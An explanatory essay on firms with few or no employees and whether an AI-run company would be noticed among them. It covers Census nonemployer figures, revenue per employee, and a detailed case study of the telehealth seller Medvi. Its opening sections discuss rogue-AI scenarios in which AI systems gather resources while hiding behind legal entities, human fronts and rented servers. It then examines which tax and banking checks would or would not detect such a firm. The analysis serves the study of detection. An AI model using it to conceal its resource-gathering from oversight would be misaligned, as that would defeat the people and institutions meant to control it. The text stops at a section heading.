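# Firms with few or no employees, and whether an AI-run firm would stand out among them

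## What does the comparison with lightly staffed firms claim?

A minimal-staff firm has very few employees of its own, or none, relative to its revenue. Examples include some trading firms, small software companies and automated online shops, as well as the millions of businesses with no payroll that the US Census Bureau calls nonemployer firms. These firms have come up in a debate about whether a company run by an AI system could be detected by its lack of employees. In such a company, the AI would make both the day-to-day and the strategic decisions, regardless of who owned the company on paper.

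The question comes from writing about AI systems that escape human control. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a forum post, argues that such a system would have to hide, improve itself and gather resources at once, and that gathering resources makes it more visible. A commenter objected that some AI start-ups already do large training runs in secret. The writer agreed but added that whoever supplies the data centres presumably knows who the customer is.

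Others expect AI-run operations to be much less visible. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines AI systems recruiting human allies to rent servers and buy property for them. The authorities could find the danger very hard to detect because the property would officially belong to people. The law professor LoPucki (2018) similarly argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that a legal entity gives an algorithm an identity under which it can trade without revealing that it is an algorithm.

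None of these writers rests the case on payroll. The argument about staff is narrower, and it runs as follows.

1. An AI system building up money would probably do it through a business, since a company can own property and sign contracts.
2. Software would do most of the work, so the business would have few employees or none.
3. Somebody in authority would notice large revenue with no staff behind it, and would look closer.
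4. Against this, many lawful firms already take in large sums with almost no staff.
5. Authorities seldom question those firms on that ground.
6. A missing payroll would therefore do little to set the AI-run firm apart.

The first three steps are the expectation and the last three are the reply to it. Someone who makes the reply can agree that the AI-run firm would have no staff and dispute only that anyone would care. The weak point is "large sums". A firm with no payroll and $40,000 a year in receipts is ordinary, but one with $40 million may not be, and an AI system accumulating money would presumably move from the first group to the second. Supporting the reply therefore takes examples with high revenue, which a count of all firms without staff doesn't provide. The reply also addresses only payroll, and a firm whose payroll attracts no interest might still attract it through its payments,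 address or supposed owner.

In financial compliance, a red flag is a feature that official guidance or a screening tool lists as a reason to look more closely. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint body of US bank supervisors, warns in *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"* that a flag is "not by itself evidence of criminal activity".

How much you can learn from a flag depends on the base rate, which is how common the flagged feature is in the whole population. A search for empty payrolls might find nearly every AI-run firm, but it would also find every honest firm with an empty payroll, and if there are many of those, the search hardly narrows the field. Screening for shell companies, which are legal entities with no significant assets or operations of their own, already has this problem. Fortune (2024) reported on a check of about 472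 million companies by Moody's Analytics, a financial data firm. The check raised almost five million flags for shell-company risk in the UK alone. In Panama, 47% of companies raised at least one flag, so an investigator there learns very little about a company from the presence of a flag alone.

### What "regulators accept" can mean

People who say that regulators accept firms without staff may mean that such firms are lawful, that authorities knowingly tolerate them, that nobody examines them, or that examiners find nothing wrong with them. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

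Company law does not generally require a business to hire anyone, so a firm can lawfully have few or no employees. Whether an AI system can lawfully control a firm is a separate and less settled question. LoPucki argued that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of American limited liability companies (LLCs) and of most company forms in most countries, though not of Indian companies, whose boards must consist of individuals. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) takes a more cautious view. It concludes that under existing rules an AI system cannot set up a corporation without legal persons to oversee its management, though an LLC without any might be possible in theory. Either way, the fact that a one-person software company is lawful does not establish that a company directed by no person is lawful.

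An authority tolerates a firm when it knows how the firm operates and decides to leave it alone. Published guidance would show this, as would a licence granted with knowledge of the facts or a regulator's written statement that it will not pursue a given practice. *The capitalist agent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the media will expose AI-run businesses and politicians will pretend to want regulation, but nothing will follow because the businesses bring in tax. This forecast may be right, but it is not evidence of toleration, because it is a guess about motives and no government it describes has yet had to make the choice.

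Often "accepted" means only that nobody looked, which doesn't show that a return would pass an audit. The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* lists 5,266,702 returns for tax year 2022 from S corporations, companies whose shareholders report its profit on their own tax returns. By the end of September 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, had closed audits of 1,279 of these returns and had another 1,145 in process, which together make about one return in 2,170. The number may still rise, because the IRS can open further audits for that year. Staffing also affects how many returns the agency audits. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, reported from a Treasury inspector general's review that the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new examinations from March 2025 to the end of the fiscal year because it was unsure what resources it would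 have.

Cases in which a firm was examined and cleared are much better evidence, but they are much scarcer. The IRS closed 428 of those 1,279 audits, about a third, without changing the return. But the figures cover S corporations of every size and aren't broken down by headcount. To show that thin staffing survives scrutiny, we would want case files or rulings in which the examiner knew that the firm had no employees, considered that fact and did not object.

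### Who watches, and what they see

Tax authorities have the most direct view of payroll. In the United States, employers report each worker's wages on Form W-2, and the 1099 forms cover many other payments, including those to contractors. The IRS matches such forms against tax returns and contacts taxpayers about discrepancies, according to its *Compliance presence*. It closed 987,460 of these cases in fiscal year 2025, while accepting most returns as filed. A firm with no employees issues no W-2s, so the IRS has none to compare with the firm's return.

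Before banks and payment companies handle a business customer's money, they carry out customer due diligence, which means checking who the customer is, who owns it and what it does. The FFIEC list gives an idea of what worries them: a business reluctant to name its officers or describe its purpose, payments that don't refer to any goods or services, several companies at one address, and transfers out of proportion to the stated business. Its entries on shell companies don't include headcount. A bank can see wages leaving an account, but only as one kind of outgoing payment among many.

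Sector regulators, such as those for finance, see what a licensed firm must report, and they need someone to answer for it. Gayan Benedict, a former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, writes in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (2025) that most regulators design their rules assuming that they can identify the responsible decision-makers and hold them to the law, and that enforcement happens within defined borders. A trading firm with three named directors satisfies all of these assumptions, however small it is.

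Online marketplaces hold a seller's account details, listings, delivery record, refunds and complaints. They can see the customer's experience better than any tax inspector can, but they normally see nothing of the seller's payroll.

The Census Bureau can count firms without employees across the whole economy because it works from tax records. But US law lets it use what it collects about an individual business only for statistical purposes, so it can describe these firms as a group but can't single any of them out.

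Outside a few regulated trades, none of these bodies routinely asks whether a person or a program made a firm's decisions. A firm's payroll is at best indirect evidence of which one did.

### Revenue per employee

The usual measure of thin staffing is revenue per employee, which is a firm's yearly revenue divided by the number of people on its payroll. Its main flaw is that it leaves out contractors and suppliers' employees, so a firm can raise the figure by outsourcing work even if the same people keep doing it.

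An invented online shop sells $3 million of garden furniture a year. It pays $1.8 million for the goods and employs twelve people at $75,000 each, which leaves a profit of $300,000. Revenue per employee is $250,000. The owner then transfers eleven of the twelve to a warehouse company and a customer-service agency, and pays those firms the same $825,000 for their work. Sales and profit haven't changed, and twelve people still do the work, but revenue per employee has risen to $3 million. If the owner transfers the twelfth person too, the ratio is undefined because the shop has no employees.

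Subtracting what the shop pays to other businesses before dividing only partly fixes the problem. The figure still nearly quadruples when the eleven leave, from $100,000 to $375,000, compared with a twelvefold rise in the cruder measure.

The effect can be very large in real companies. In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, the management scholar Davis (2026) cites the delivery company DoorDash, which has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees, or roughly 340 drivers per employee. Dividing DoorDash's revenue by its number of employees leaves out nearly everyone who delivers the food.

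A high figure is therefore poor evidence that software does the work, and anyone screening for high figures would pick up many firms that merely outsource. An AI-run firm could outsource too, so it would not necessarily be a business without people. Its payroll might be empty while couriers, accountants and freelance designers dealt with it every week, and an inspector could question any of them.

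### From automated to AI-run

Whether a firm is "automated" or "AI-run" depends on who makes its decisions, not just on how many people it employs. Andres Knobel, a researcher on company ownership, illustrates the difference in the Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025) with a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another. The program carries out its owner's instructions, so the owner still controls the company. But if a system decides with substantial autonomy, in ways that even its developers cannot predict or control, a founder who merely paid for the service might have no real influence over what the company does.

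Most of today's minimal-staff firms belong at the automated end. Benedict names the trading firm XTX Markets among companies whose systems look like early versions of autonomous organisations, but places those systems within existing corporate structures. Davis describes some online retailers as "nothing but a web page". They take orders, pass them to vendors and collect the money, and they also belong at the automated end when a human owner has chosen the goods and set the rules.

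Further along the scale, software proposes actions and an owner approves them. Paperclip, an open-source program, arranges AI agents as a company with an organisation chart, goals, budgets and approval gates, where a person must agree before work continues. In *Paperclip AI Review 2026*, the software engineer Ganglani (2026) tried to build a "zero-human" company with it over a weekend and concluded that it still needs a human. Skyfall AI, a start-up, wants to go beyond approval. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026), published in July, reports that Skyfall plans to buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million and let its AI oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while human involvement gradually shrinks. Such a firm would start with an ordinary owner and trading history, and would keep its name as it moved along the scale.

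One small experiment is close to being an AI-run firm. According to Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, a human opened the accounts, handed over a prepaid card and stepped back, and an AI system now chooses what to sell, at what price and to whom. The business started with $100 and a target of $10,000 in sixty days, and had taken in nothing by the end of the second day. The AI's role is disclosed on the site, so the experiment doesn't test whether anyone would notice an AI-run firm that didn't disclose it.

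The most lightly staffed firm would have a person in name only. Shawn Bayern, the law professor whose work LoPucki builds on, argued on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that one cooperating human is enough to authorise software that is autonomous in practice, and that this person's formal power to change the company's operating agreement makes little difference. It is not known whether such firms exist. Knobel goes further in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), a column in ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, and writes that companies with no human at all may already exist with no one checking.

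When a firm does have a person in a nominal role, that person is also the first one to question. LoPucki notes that investigators of criminal companies find that front men usually confess when the police confront them.

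## How many firms have few or no employees?

The United States had 30,427,808 businesses with no paid employees in 2023, according to the Census Bureau (2026). Together they took in nearly $1.8 trillion, an average of about $59,000 each. Press reports often still give the previous year's figures. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*, cites 29.8 million firms and $1.7 trillion, and notes that the data are from 2022.

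Nonemployer firms made up about 84% of American businesses in 2023 but took in under 4% of the receipts. These shares are based on the Census Bureau's (2025) count of 36.4 million businesses of all kinds, with $50.0 trillion in receipts. The Bureau also puts nonemployers' receipts at 6.4% of gross domestic product, but this comparison overstates their size because receipts are gross sales and GDP includes only the value added at each stage.

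According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Census Bureau counts each separate tax return from a business without paid employees as one firm if it shows at least $1,000 in receipts, or at least $1 if the business is in construction. Someone who drives a taxi and also tunes pianos can therefore count as two firms.

In *Business owners and the self-employed*, Goetz, Hyatt and colleagues (2025) linked these tax filings to the businesses' owners. Of about 31.5 million nonemployer businesses in 2019, 85% were sole proprietorships, which one person owns directly. Another 8% were partnerships, and fewer than 7% were corporations. In more than half of the matches between an owner and a business, the owner also had a wage or salary job.

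An AI system would presumably use a company, so corporations without employees are a closer comparison than sole proprietorships. There were around two million of these corporations. The true number of companies without employees is higher, because a limited liability company with one owner normally files its taxes as a sole proprietorship.

The number of nonemployer firms has also grown faster, by an average of 2.7% a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 1.1% for employer firms, according to the Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025). Much of this growth has little to do with software replacing staff. Taxi and limousine services alone added nearly 122,000 nonemployer firms in 2023, about a fifth of that year's net increase.

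### Firms with more than a million dollars

We can learn little about the firms with high revenue from an average of $59,000. The Census Bureau sorts nonemployer firms into eleven classes by receipts. Lauderdale's article *Million-dollar, one-person businesses double in 2022*, on the website Self Employed, gives the Bureau's numbers for the top three.

| Receipts in the year | Firms in 2021 | Firms in 2022 | Share of all nonemployer firms in 2022 |
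|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $2.49 million | 53,460 | 104,525 | 1 in 285 |
| $2.5 million to $4.99 million | 3,593 | 11,314 | 1 in 2,600 |
| $5 million or more | 769 | 965 | 1 in 31,000 |

About 116,800 nonemployer firms, or one in 255, had receipts above $1 million in 2022. Together they took in at least $138 billion, or 8% of all nonemployer receipts. This estimate assumes that each firm had only the minimum for its receipts class.

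Lauderdale attributes the doubling to economic recovery, automation, AI and side businesses that became full-time work. But the Census Bureau also changed its counting rules for 2022. Its *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology* explains that the count leaves out any firm whose receipts exceed a maximum for its industry, on the assumption that such a firm has employees. The maximum may be higher for investors and entertainers than for restaurants, which are unlikely to take in large sums without staff. The Bureau warns users to take the new maximums into account when comparing 2022 with earlier years.

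*The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), by economists at the payments company Stripe, reports that the Bureau raised the limits after noticing people in some sectors who had substantial revenue but didn't seem to be hiring. Many firms may therefore have entered the table in 2022 without growing, and the published totals don't show how much of the doubling is real.

Under its receipts limits, the Census Bureau treats high revenue without payroll as a sign that its records may be wrong. The largest group of businesses it removes from the count consists of establishments that belong to large companies but aren't linked to them in its records. It also tries to remove firms that lease their entire workforce from a professional employer organisation, which acts as the legal employer and runs the payroll. Such a firm could have forty people working for it and no payroll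 of its own. The Bureau has no reliable way to identify these firms, so it relies on the receipts limits to catch them. Removal from the table has no other consequence for a firm, because the Bureau may use the data only for statistics.

Most of the firms left in the top class, those with over $5 million in 2022, are in two sectors. The Census Bureau (2025) counted 542 in finance and insurance and 322 in arts, entertainment and recreation. Transport and warehousing had 40, wholesale 29, retail 25 and professional services five. The first two sectors dominate because an investor can earn millions from capital, and a singer from songs already recorded, without a payroll.

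Software publishers belong to the information sector, which is missing from that list. Some software firms may still have taken in $5 million without employees but been excluded by the limit for their industry.

High receipts don't necessarily mean high profits, either. A wholesaler who buys goods for $5.7 million and sells them for $6 million is in the top receipts class, with $300,000 left to cover all other costs. An AI system trying to accumulate money would need profits, which the receipts classes don't measure.

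### Companies with no staff by design

The Census count leaves out several kinds of business, including funds, trusts and other financial vehicles, and the category that contains holding companies. Many of these have no employees by design.

A holding company owns shares in other companies and collects their dividends, while the employees work for those companies. A securitisation vehicle sells bonds and uses the money to buy a pool of loans, such as mortgages. A separate firm collects the borrowers' payments, which then go to the bondholders. Many investment funds have a board but no employees, because an outside management company chooses the investments for a fee. A royalty trust receives part of the income from oil wells or mines that another company operates, and a trustee, often a bank, distributes it to the trust's investors.

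Entities like these can handle hundreds of millions of dollars without any employees. Banks and regulators are familiar with this arrangement, although some tax laws treat a lack of staff as grounds for doubt. These entities are therefore better evidence than the millions of sole proprietors that lawful businesses can have high revenue and no staff.

Securitisation vehicles are less useful as a comparison for an AI-run firm. Each has a narrow purpose, and its contracts name the companies that do the work, so an inspector can look up who collects the mortgage payments. An AI-run firm that moved freely between lines of business would have no such contracts to show why it had no employees.

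### Stripe's count of one-person businesses

The Census figures end in 2023, too early to reflect much of what AI agents can do now. Stripe has more recent figures on people who run a business alone, whom it calls "solopreneurs". According to International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026), the number earning more than $1 million more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the numbers earning more than $5 million and more than $10 million nearly tripled. Stripe doesn't attribute all of this growth to AI.

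The group above $1 million numbers in the thousands on Stripe's platform, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of a Wall Street Journal report. Neither article gives the size of the group above $10 million, which matters because a rise from 20 firms to 60 would mean much less for the comparison than a rise from 2,000 to 6,000.

It is also hard to confirm that these businesses have only one operator. A payments company can see what customers pay a business, but not how many people did the work. Tedeschi and colleagues say that Stripe "cannot distinguish between solopreneurs and employers among business sign-ups". The accuracy of any count of solo businesses by revenue therefore depends on other evidence about who works there. Growth in Stripe's own customer base could also raise the count, even if such businesses had become no more common in the economy.

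Stripe also reports figures for all businesses, which don't depend on identifying solo operators. Among businesses that went live on Stripe in 2025, the share that reached $1 million in cumulative revenue within a year was roughly 30% higher than among those that started in 2023, and about three times as high as among those that started in 2019.

Government records of new business applications add some support. The Census Bureau uses a statistical model to estimate which applicants are likely to hire within two years. Over the eighteen months before Stripe's analysis, the number of likely employers stayed fairly stable while total applications surged, so most of the growth came from applicants that the bureau didn't consider likely to hire. Many of these applicants may never start trading, though.

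Tedeschi and colleagues considered whether fraud could explain the surge. In 2020 the Paycheck Protection Program, a federal loan scheme, required little more than an employer identification number from applicants, which gave people a reason to register businesses they never meant to run. The economists argue that no comparable subsidy exists now and that registrations have also risen in Australia, Finland and France. They also argue that new businesses on Stripe reach substantial sales sooner than earlier ones did, whereas a wave of inactive companies would have made that slower. None of these arguments depends on how many employees the businesses have.

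Counts of "solo founders" measure founders rather than employees. Solo Founders (2026) reports that 63% of the C corporations (companies taxed separately from their owners) formed through Stripe's incorporation service in the second quarter of 2026 had a single founder. A single founder can still hire fifty people, so this figure is weak evidence of how many employees these companies have.

### Ben Broca's company

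Ben Broca's company is an example of these high-revenue businesses. According to 凤凰网科技, Broca started it in December 2025 to sell AI tools to entrepreneurs. Within months it had 10,000 paying customers and was on course for $10 million in revenue in 2026. Broca has no staff and usually works from his living room in Sausalito, California. AI tools handle his email, help him write and debug code, answer customers, set up subscriptions and process refunds.

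He has also raised $30 million from investors. He says he saved millions of dollars in salaries by not hiring software engineers. But Broca was losing money on many customers because of what he paid Anthropic to use its Claude models, and he later switched to free Chinese ones. Nolan reports that monthly AI bills at lean start-ups can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, which can be comparable to the salaries they replace. Broca's company would look very efficient by revenue per employee even in months when it lost money.

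With $10 million in receipts, the company would be well inside the Census Bureau's top class, but it might not count as a nonemployer firm. Goetz and colleagues explain that shareholders who do substantial work for their own corporation can be required to take a wage from it. If Broca's company is a corporation and pays him a wage, it counts as an employer with a payroll of one. The nonemployer count therefore misses some one-person companies, and it also includes some firms that lease a full workforce.

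Even the people involved may find it hard to say when a company stops being a one-person business. Claire Vo runs ChatPRD, an AI service for product managers with more than 100,000 users. By the Chinese account, she worked alone for nine months and then hired an engineer. International Business Times reports that she remains the only full-time human employee, with nine AI agents for jobs such as answering sales inquiries and managing her calendar. Both accounts can be true if the engineer worked part-time or has since left.

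Neither company is AI-run in the sense used here. Broca says he enjoys making every decision himself, and his investors and customers know who he is. His company is good evidence that a business can openly have high revenue and almost no staff, but it still has a person whom an inspector could question.

### Ventures that earn little

Most one-person ventures make far less than Broca's. Stripe's *Solo founding is at an all-time high* covers start-ups with one founder that incorporated through Stripe. The median start-up's revenue in its first six months fell by 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top tenth rose by 19%. The top tenth now make about 61 times as much as the median, up from 34 times four years earlier. AI tools seem to have helped the most successful founders much more than the typical one, but the tools also make it easier to start a weak business, which would lower the median.

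The Chinese account includes two smaller examples. Troy Johnston, in Florida, used AI to write an app that helps people get more out of their credit cards. He has no employees, and the app makes about $3,000 a month in profit. Samir Ahmad left Verizon after almost twenty years to start a coaching and consulting business, using AI for the business plan and marketing. The business closed within months, and he now works full-time at a utility company.

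The smallest firms often close or become inactive, with or without AI. Goetz and colleagues found that 36% of sole proprietorships operating in 2018 without an employer identification number were inactive or gone by 2019. An authority would have little reason to think a business with no staff was unusual if it had low revenue or disappeared after a year.

### No payroll and high revenue together

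More than 30 million American businesses have no payroll, far too many for anyone to investigate, but few have high revenue. In 2022, about 117,000 of them had receipts of at least $1 million, and 965 had at least $5 million. Revenue on that scale is unremarkable for a firm with staff, since the average US employer takes in about $8 million a year.

A tax inspector's list would have more than 965 entries, because it would include the subsidiaries, staff-leasing firms and financial vehicles that the Census Bureau tries to leave out. An inspector could check the explanation for many of those against a parent company's records or a management contract. The remaining investors, entertainers and traders might still be few enough to examine one by one, and an AI-run firm of that size would be among them.

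## Has a one-person billion-dollar company appeared?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer in 2023 that he and some friends who run technology companies had a betting pool on the first year with "a one-person billion-dollar company". He thought such a company had been unimaginable before AI but would now happen. *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) reported the remark the following February.

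In May 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic, when a one-person billion-dollar company would appear, and he answered 2026, according to the technology site Analytics Drift. He was 70 to 80 percent confident. He expected the company to come from a field such as proprietary trading, in which a firm trades with its own money, or software tools for developers, or from a business that could automate its customer service.

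"Billion-dollar company" can refer to a company's valuation or its annual revenue. Confino takes Altman to mean the first, since a "unicorn" is a start-up with a valuation of at least $1 billion. The two can differ greatly. Instagram had no revenue when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion. A tax return shows a company's revenue but not its valuation, so a one-person company could fulfil Altman's prediction without reporting revenue that an inspector would find unusual.

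"One-person" is just as vague, and may mean one founder, one owner, one employee or one person doing all the work. Dan Sutera, a start-up founder, told Confino that he expected some companies to earn the title on a technicality by hiring contractors, and that he would put an asterisk next to them.

### Small software companies

The idea that a tiny company could sell for an enormous price is older than today's AI systems. Software costs little to copy, so a company can serve millions of extra users without hiring in proportion. In four well-known sales, buyers paid such prices for companies with few employees.

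| Company | Year of sale | Price | Employees | Price per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 2012 | $1 billion | 13 | $77 million |
| WhatsApp | 2014 | $19 billion | 55 | $345 million |
| Plenty of Fish | 2015 | $575 million | about 75 | $8 million |
| Base44 | 2025 | about $80 million | 8 | $10 million |

Plenty of Fish, a dating website, is the most useful of these examples on staffing. Confino notes that it made $10 million in profit in 2008, when its founder, Markus Frind, was its only employee. That was eighteen years before Ben Broca's AI company was on course for $10 million in revenue. Frind had hired about 75 people by the time he sold the site.

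Base44, whose software builds apps from written descriptions, is a common example of what one founder can do with AI. Maor Shlomo started it alone and owned it, but he had eight employees when the website builder Wix agreed to buy it about six months later. Lovable, a Swedish company with a similar product, reached $100 million in annualised revenue in July 2025 with 45 employees, or about $2.2 million per employee. Both companies had very few workers by ordinary standards, but neither was close to having only one.

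James Currier, a venture capitalist, told Confino that he expected a unicorn with three people rather than one, partly because people who work alone get lonely and make bad decisions. He and another investor, Alex Gurevich, thought consumer software was the most likely field. Gurevich also suggested an online shop selling directly to consumers, and the company most people heard about in 2026 was much closer to that.

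### Medvi's two employees

Matthew Gallagher launched Medvi from his house in Los Angeles in September 2024 with $20,000, according to Analytics Drift. Medvi sells compounded versions of GLP-1 drugs, a class of medicines for diabetes and weight loss. Pharmacies prepare compounded drugs, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review their safety, effectiveness or quality before they go on sale.

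The New York Times profiled Medvi on April 2, 2026. The company had reported $401 million in revenue for 2025, its first full calendar year, from 250,000 customers. Telecare Aware's *NY Times’ highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait* (2026) gives its net profit as $65 million, or 16.2% of revenue, and its projected 2026 sales as $1.8 billion. Medvi had two full-time employees, Gallagher and his brother Elliot.

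Medvi is a private company, but these figures have had some checking. According to Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, the Times said it had access to Medvi's financial records to verify revenue and profit. Some readers remained doubtful. A search-traffic specialist thought Medvi's website had far too few visitors for the sales it reported, and an accountant recommended an audit.

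If the figures are right, Medvi took in about $200 million per employee in 2025. Hims & Hers, a much larger public company in the same business, had $2.4 billion in revenue and 2,442 employees, or about $983,000 per employee. At that ratio, Medvi's sales would have required about 408 employees.

Many of the missing 406 worked for other companies, so revenue per employee doesn't count them. Medvi had about $336 million in costs. Even if each brother had taken a $1 million salary, more than 99% of that money would have gone to other people and businesses.

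Outsourcing doesn't explain the whole gap. After paying for outsourced work, the company still had over $32 million in profit for each of its two employees. A tax inspector who knew nothing about telehealth would probably find that remarkable.

### Who did the rest of the work

Gallagher told the Times that he built Medvi with AI services including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and the image and video generators Midjourney and Runway. But he relied on two companies for doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance: OpenLoop Health and CareValidate, which Buntz describes as "telehealth-in-a-box". According to Medvi's website, OpenLoop's clinicians decide whether to prescribe. Contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies did other work.

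Keeler (2026), in *The MEDVi Files*, reconstructed more of the arrangement from court filings. Triad Rx, a pharmacy, compounded and shipped the tablets Medvi sold of tirzepatide, the active ingredient in the brand-name drugs Mounjaro and Zepbound. Plaintiffs suing OpenLoop and Triad Rx allege that the same family owns both, and Keeler found state records that seem to support this.

The plaintiffs also say Medvi is one of at least a dozen nearly identical storefronts selling the same product through OpenLoop's network. In its marketing guide, OpenLoop offered potential partners page layouts, marketing plans, prescribing, pharmacy services and payment handling. According to the plaintiffs, the storefronts had no inventory, pharmacy licence or clinical staff of their own. In its defence, OpenLoop says that it supplies software and administrative support, and that Medvi is a separate business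 that controlled what customers saw.

So Medvi's structure was not unusual in its market. A regulator searching for telehealth sellers without doctors or warehouses would have found many others, and would have needed another criterion to distinguish Medvi from them.

Medvi also got many of its customers through outside affiliate marketers, who advertise a company's products and take a fee for each customer they bring in. Gallagher told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising went through them. One affiliate, a Canadian company called The Offer, signed a contract with Medvi in September 2024 and later told a court that it had brought in tens of millions of dollars in monthly revenue. Medvi put tracking code on its web pages so that The Offer could count the customers it had sent.

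AI therefore seems to have replaced staff mainly in programming, design and advertising, while people at other companies did the medical and physical work. Gallagher also remained in charge. Medvi is good evidence that a business with two people on its payroll can reach hundreds of millions in revenue, but it is not good evidence that an AI system can run a business.

### Does Medvi fulfil the prediction?

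Medvi had not met either version of the billion-dollar test when it became famous. The $1.8 billion figure was a forecast of its 2026 revenue, and its 2025 revenue was less than a quarter of that. Some articles misreport the forecast as a valuation. Pharma Now's *Medvi's GLP-1 Model Exposes Compounding Enforcement Gaps* (2026), for example, describes the company as "valued at $1.8 billion". According to Analytics Drift, Gallagher raised no venture capital, so no investment round had valued the company.

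A $1 billion valuation would be a little over fifteen times Medvi's 2025 profit. That is conceivable for a company growing so fast, but its legal position would worry a buyer. US law generally bars pharmacies from compounding copies of approved drugs, with exceptions that include shortages. Buntz reports that the FDA declared the shortage of tirzepatide injections over in December 2024 and the shortage of semaglutide, the ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, over in February 2025. Many sellers then added ingredients such as vitamin B12 and argued that the result was no longer a copy. On April 1, 2026, the day before the Times profile, the FDA said that such a mixture may still count as a copy unless the prescriber documents a significant difference for the particular patient.

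Medvi also wasn't a one-person company. Gallagher was its sole owner, but his brother worked there full-time. It would also need a large asterisk under Sutera's approach, which puts one next to companies that rely on contractors.

In April 2026 Medvi claimed on its website to have more than 500,000 patients, twice the number of customers it had reported for the end of 2025, although it may count patients and customers differently. Medvi is private, so it does not have to publish accounts that would show whether it is on track to meet its forecast. Amodei's deadline is the end of December 2026, and Medvi could still meet a loose reading of his prediction by passing $1 billion in revenue for the year. It cannot meet a strict reading because it has two employees.

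### What brought Medvi scrutiny

Private complaints about Medvi began nine months before the FDA wrote to it. In May 2025 Jona Siuksta sued the company in Florida, alleging that it had sent text advertisements to a number on the National Do Not Call Registry. Medvi did not respond. Siuksta later dropped the case, and Keeler suggests the two sides may have settled.

In the same month, the news site Futurism reported that Medvi's website used AI-generated pictures of patients. Its before-and-after photographs were old ones that had circulated online for years, with the faces swapped using AI. The site also displayed the logos of The New York Times, Bloomberg and Forbes, though none of them had covered the company. At least one doctor listed on the site told Futurism that he had no connection with Medvi and wanted his name removed.

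Later in 2025, Kymberly Starling sued Medvi in California over unsolicited texts. This time Medvi filed an answer, denying that it had sent unlawful messages. In November a customer from North Carolina sued OpenLoop and Triad Rx over tirzepatide tablets bought through Medvi, alleging that digestive enzymes destroy the drug before it reaches the blood. Medvi is not a defendant in that case, though Keeler points out that far more of the complaint is about Medvi than about any other storefront.

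The Offer sued in December, after a competitor of Medvi's had bought the affiliate's business and Medvi had then left two invoices unpaid, totaling $1,061,535. Gallagher told the court under oath that Medvi "has the funds to pay the due balance but chooses not to". In early March 2026 the judge let The Offer attach Medvi's assets, securing them in case they are needed to pay the debt. The order also covered Gallagher's assets, because he had personally guaranteed Medvi's payments under the contract.

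In its warning letter of February 20, 2026, the FDA objected that Medvi's website falsely suggested that the company compounded its own drugs. It also objected to phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®", which it said implied FDA approval or evaluation. It warned that it could seize products or seek an injunction if Medvi did not correct the violations. The agency sent letters to Medvi and 29 other telehealth companies that day and made them public on March 3, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*.

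On March 20 Dallas James sued Medvi under California's anti-spam law. He alleges that it pays affiliates who send mass emails with false sender details. The email he gives as an example lists the postal address "123 Wellness Blvd, Healthtown, USA". James seeks $1,000 per email for a group of at least 100,000 people, so the claim would be worth at least $100 million if a court accepted it in full.

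The Times profile prompted other journalists to look at Medvi's advertising. On April 3 Buntz's publication searched Meta's public ad library and found more than 5,000 active results for Medvi. Many ran under the names of apparently invented doctors, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Business Insider linked another to an Angolan phone number. After its reporters raised the matter with Gallagher, the number of active advertisements fell to roughly 2,800. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* criticised the Times, arguing that its profile had given Medvi the press coverage the company's website had earlier pretended to have.

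The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has brought cases against several telehealth companies. But private plaintiffs brought all the court cases involving Medvi that Keeler listed on April 7. Consumer advocates have criticised the company, and Gallagher has cited the FTC's rules in its defence, but neither is an FTC action. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may be investigating Medvi, and it is unclear whether the agency has acted since April.

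### Gallagher's replies

Medvi responded to the FDA's warning in a statement on April 8, claiming that an affiliate marketer owned medvi.io, the website the agency had cited, and that the FDA had never written to Medvi itself. Buntz found this hard to reconcile with the letter, which was addressed to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" at a Delaware address and included a Medvi email address.

Gallagher told Business Insider that Medvi's policy was to disclose when a doctor in an advertisement was an actor or AI-generated, or else not to use one. He said the company worked to take down affiliates' advertisements that broke the policy. According to the April 8 statement, Medvi had only "recently become aware" of some of them. But on April 3, Gallagher had defended images of invented doctors on social media by comparing them with stock photographs of doctors.

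He also defended the business model, arguing that companies have long sold what others supply under their own brands and that critics were only now discovering this. He said the model had pushed drug makers to lower their prices and made treatment available to people at home. His first point is fair, since many respectable companies put their names on goods that others make. But it doesn't answer the complaints about false advertising, which would be just as serious if Medvi had employed its own pharmacists.

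### Did any authority object to the headcount?

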